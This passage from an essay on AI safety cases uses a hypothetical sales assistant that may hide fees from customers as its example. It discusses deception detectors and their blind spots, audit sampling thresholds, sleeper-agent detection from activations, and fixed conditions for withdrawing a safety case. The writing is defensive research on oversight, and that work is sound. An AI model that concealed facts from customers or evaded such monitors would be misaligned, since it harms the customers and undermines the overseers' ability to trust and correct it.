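| The audit and the detector share a blind spot | Count shared misses on planted objectives; grade random unflagged conversations | Seven or more concealing conversations in a monthly sample of 1,250 | The checkout page shows all fees and terms itself |
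| The assistant has an untested kind of objective | A separate team plants objectives of its own choosing | The audit misses one of them, or a related model shows a new kind | The assistant cannot complete sales or change accounts |

A new catalogue can reveal something the detector was not built to find. The graders should not see the new labels, or they might read concealment into innocent conversations. A few confirmed cases would not refute the claim, which allows for up to 2,500 missed cases in a million conversations. A new *kind* of concealment is more serious, because the 80% hit rate does not cover it. The company would have to collect examples and measure the hit rate again.

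The review threshold of seven in the second row is based on the claimed miss rate. If the detector misses 0.24% of conversations, a random sample of 1,250 should contain about three missed conversations, and the chance of finding seven or more is about 3%. But if the true rate were twice as high, a single month's sample would trigger a review only about 39% of the time, so the company should also add up the results over several months.

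Graders reviewing a random sample also can't notice that the assistant left out a fact about the product if they don't know that fact themselves, and they may have missed the same kind of omission in the original audit. Customer complaints and refund requests are a useful extra check because they come from people who learned the missing fact later.

No list of tests covers every kind of objective, so the last defeater never goes away completely. The safeguard matters more here than the test, because an assistant that cannot change accounts can do only limited damage through conversation, even if it has an objective that nobody thought of.

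Some changes should end the safety case without any test. For the sales assistant, retraining or access to new tools would be enough. The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case ask developers to state, among other things, which model version and deployment their case covers, at what capability levels it stops holding, and what evidence would overturn it. A developer who uses interpretability should also list the frozen detector and every step that depends on a label.

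### Whether the second version claims too little

The first version of the claim is that the assistant has no hidden objective. The second is only that the assistant will seldom conceal facts in one kind of conversation for six months, so someone could object that this claim is too weak to justify a release.

Whether that is true depends on what the assistant can do. Buhl and colleagues limit their sketch to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. They multiply the most damage one decision could do by the number of decisions made before the developer can correct the model, then compare the result with the total value at stake. If a concealed fee costs a customer at most $60 and the assistant has 5,000 sales conversations before the company can correct it, the loss is at most $300,000, even if the assistant conceals the fee every time. A company could compare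 that with its insurance coverage or set money aside for refunds.

The same argument would not justify releasing an agent that can change security software on millions of computers. A 1% failure rate is far too high when one failure could be a disaster, as the CrowdStrike update was. The developer would have to gather much better evidence, set stricter limits on what the agent may do, or not release it. Going back to the first version of the argument would not help, because it makes a stronger claim from the same evidence and so is less likely to be true.

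Working on a real deployment can also show that a standard argument doesn't fit. Anthropic described its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk as roughly a complete safety case and as "uncharted territory for the field". *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, produced a 60-page report with nine representative routes to catastrophic harm, and revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. A narrow claim about a known deployment at least gives investigators something definite to check.

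### Whether it still needs interpretability

If the argument consists of measured rates and ordinary safeguards, interpretability may seem unnecessary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* asks more generally whether we would still need mechanistic understanding if we could guarantee a system's safety in some other way, and suggests that better training may reduce the need over time.

Nobody can currently give such a guarantee. The same review describes "sleeper agents", models with deceptive behaviour that standard behavioural tests do not reveal. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues detected this behaviour from the models' activations. In the sales example, the intervention and the detector both use activations, and black-box tests could not directly replace either.

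The objection is stronger against the catalogue itself. A linear probe and a vector computed from pairs of prompts need no list of features, so the second version could exist without one. The catalogue suggested a direction and perhaps some conversations to read. That could still be valuable if nobody would otherwise have looked for concealed fees, and the company can measure that value by comparing audits with and without the catalogue. If the catalogue adds nothing, the company should spend the money on something else and remove the catalogue from the safety case, where it would only be another part that might fail.

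### Preventing a developer from explaining every failure away

A safety argument that treats labels as provisional could become too flexible. The company might say the "deception" label was never reliable when the latent is active, but cite the latent as reassurance when it is inactive. Each reinterpretation could sound reasonable, and no result would count against the release.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) calls this sort of problem pathological coherence. It suggests asking whether a case leaves out awkward facts, absorbs anomalies too easily, or is coherent only because its writers have narrowed the boundary of the system. A company would fail the last test if it answered each new failure by removing another type of conversation from its claim.

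The paper allows a safety case to include statements that aren't literally true. Engineers use simplifications that are false but "true enough" for a decision, which the paper, following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, calls felicitous falsehoods. "Latent 20,117 detects concealment" might be one. To decide whether such gaps in understanding are acceptable, the paper proposes keeping a register that records whether the decision-maker understands each item and whether the decision depends on understanding it. Nobody fully understands the sales assistant's "deception" latent. In the first version, the decision depends on understanding it, so the company has to resolve the doubt, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or not release the assistant. In the second version it doesn't, so the company can record the gap and proceed.

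Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company and on a published argument about the dangers of superintelligence. They did not test whether it improves real decisions, and a developer could fill in the register as loosely as any other form. Conditions for withdrawal that the developer fixes in advance are harder to evade. For the sales assistant, they might be:

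- The company withdraws the hit rate if the detector catches fewer than 70% of 300 fresh concealing conversations.
- It withdraws the whole case if it retrains the assistant or gives it new tools.
- It suspends sales conversations if a review lasts longer than 30 days.
- It may replace a failed claim with a weaker one only as a new case, with new test conversations, and the old claim stays on record as withdrawn.

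Grosse's rule about features of high concern is also a condition fixed in advance, and a much stricter one, but it refers to features in a catalogue. If the company trained a new autoencoder and the troublesome feature disappeared, the condition could no longer be met, even though the model was the same. Saving the feature's encoder weights and threshold before release would close this loophole. The company could still add detectors from later catalogues, but could not remove the original without new evidence that it was faulty.

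Fixed conditions don't help if the company chooses thresholds that it can't fail, or if the same managers decide both when to release the model and whether to withdraw the safety case. Someone outside the release team should therefore keep the test conversations and run the checks, and an outside reviewer should see the thresholds before the results come in. Independent reviewers will sometimes insist on withdrawing a sound case. For example, a detector with a true hit rate of 76% will score below 70% on 300 conversations less than 1% of the time. That risk is worth accepting for a condition that can't be renegotiated after the result is known.
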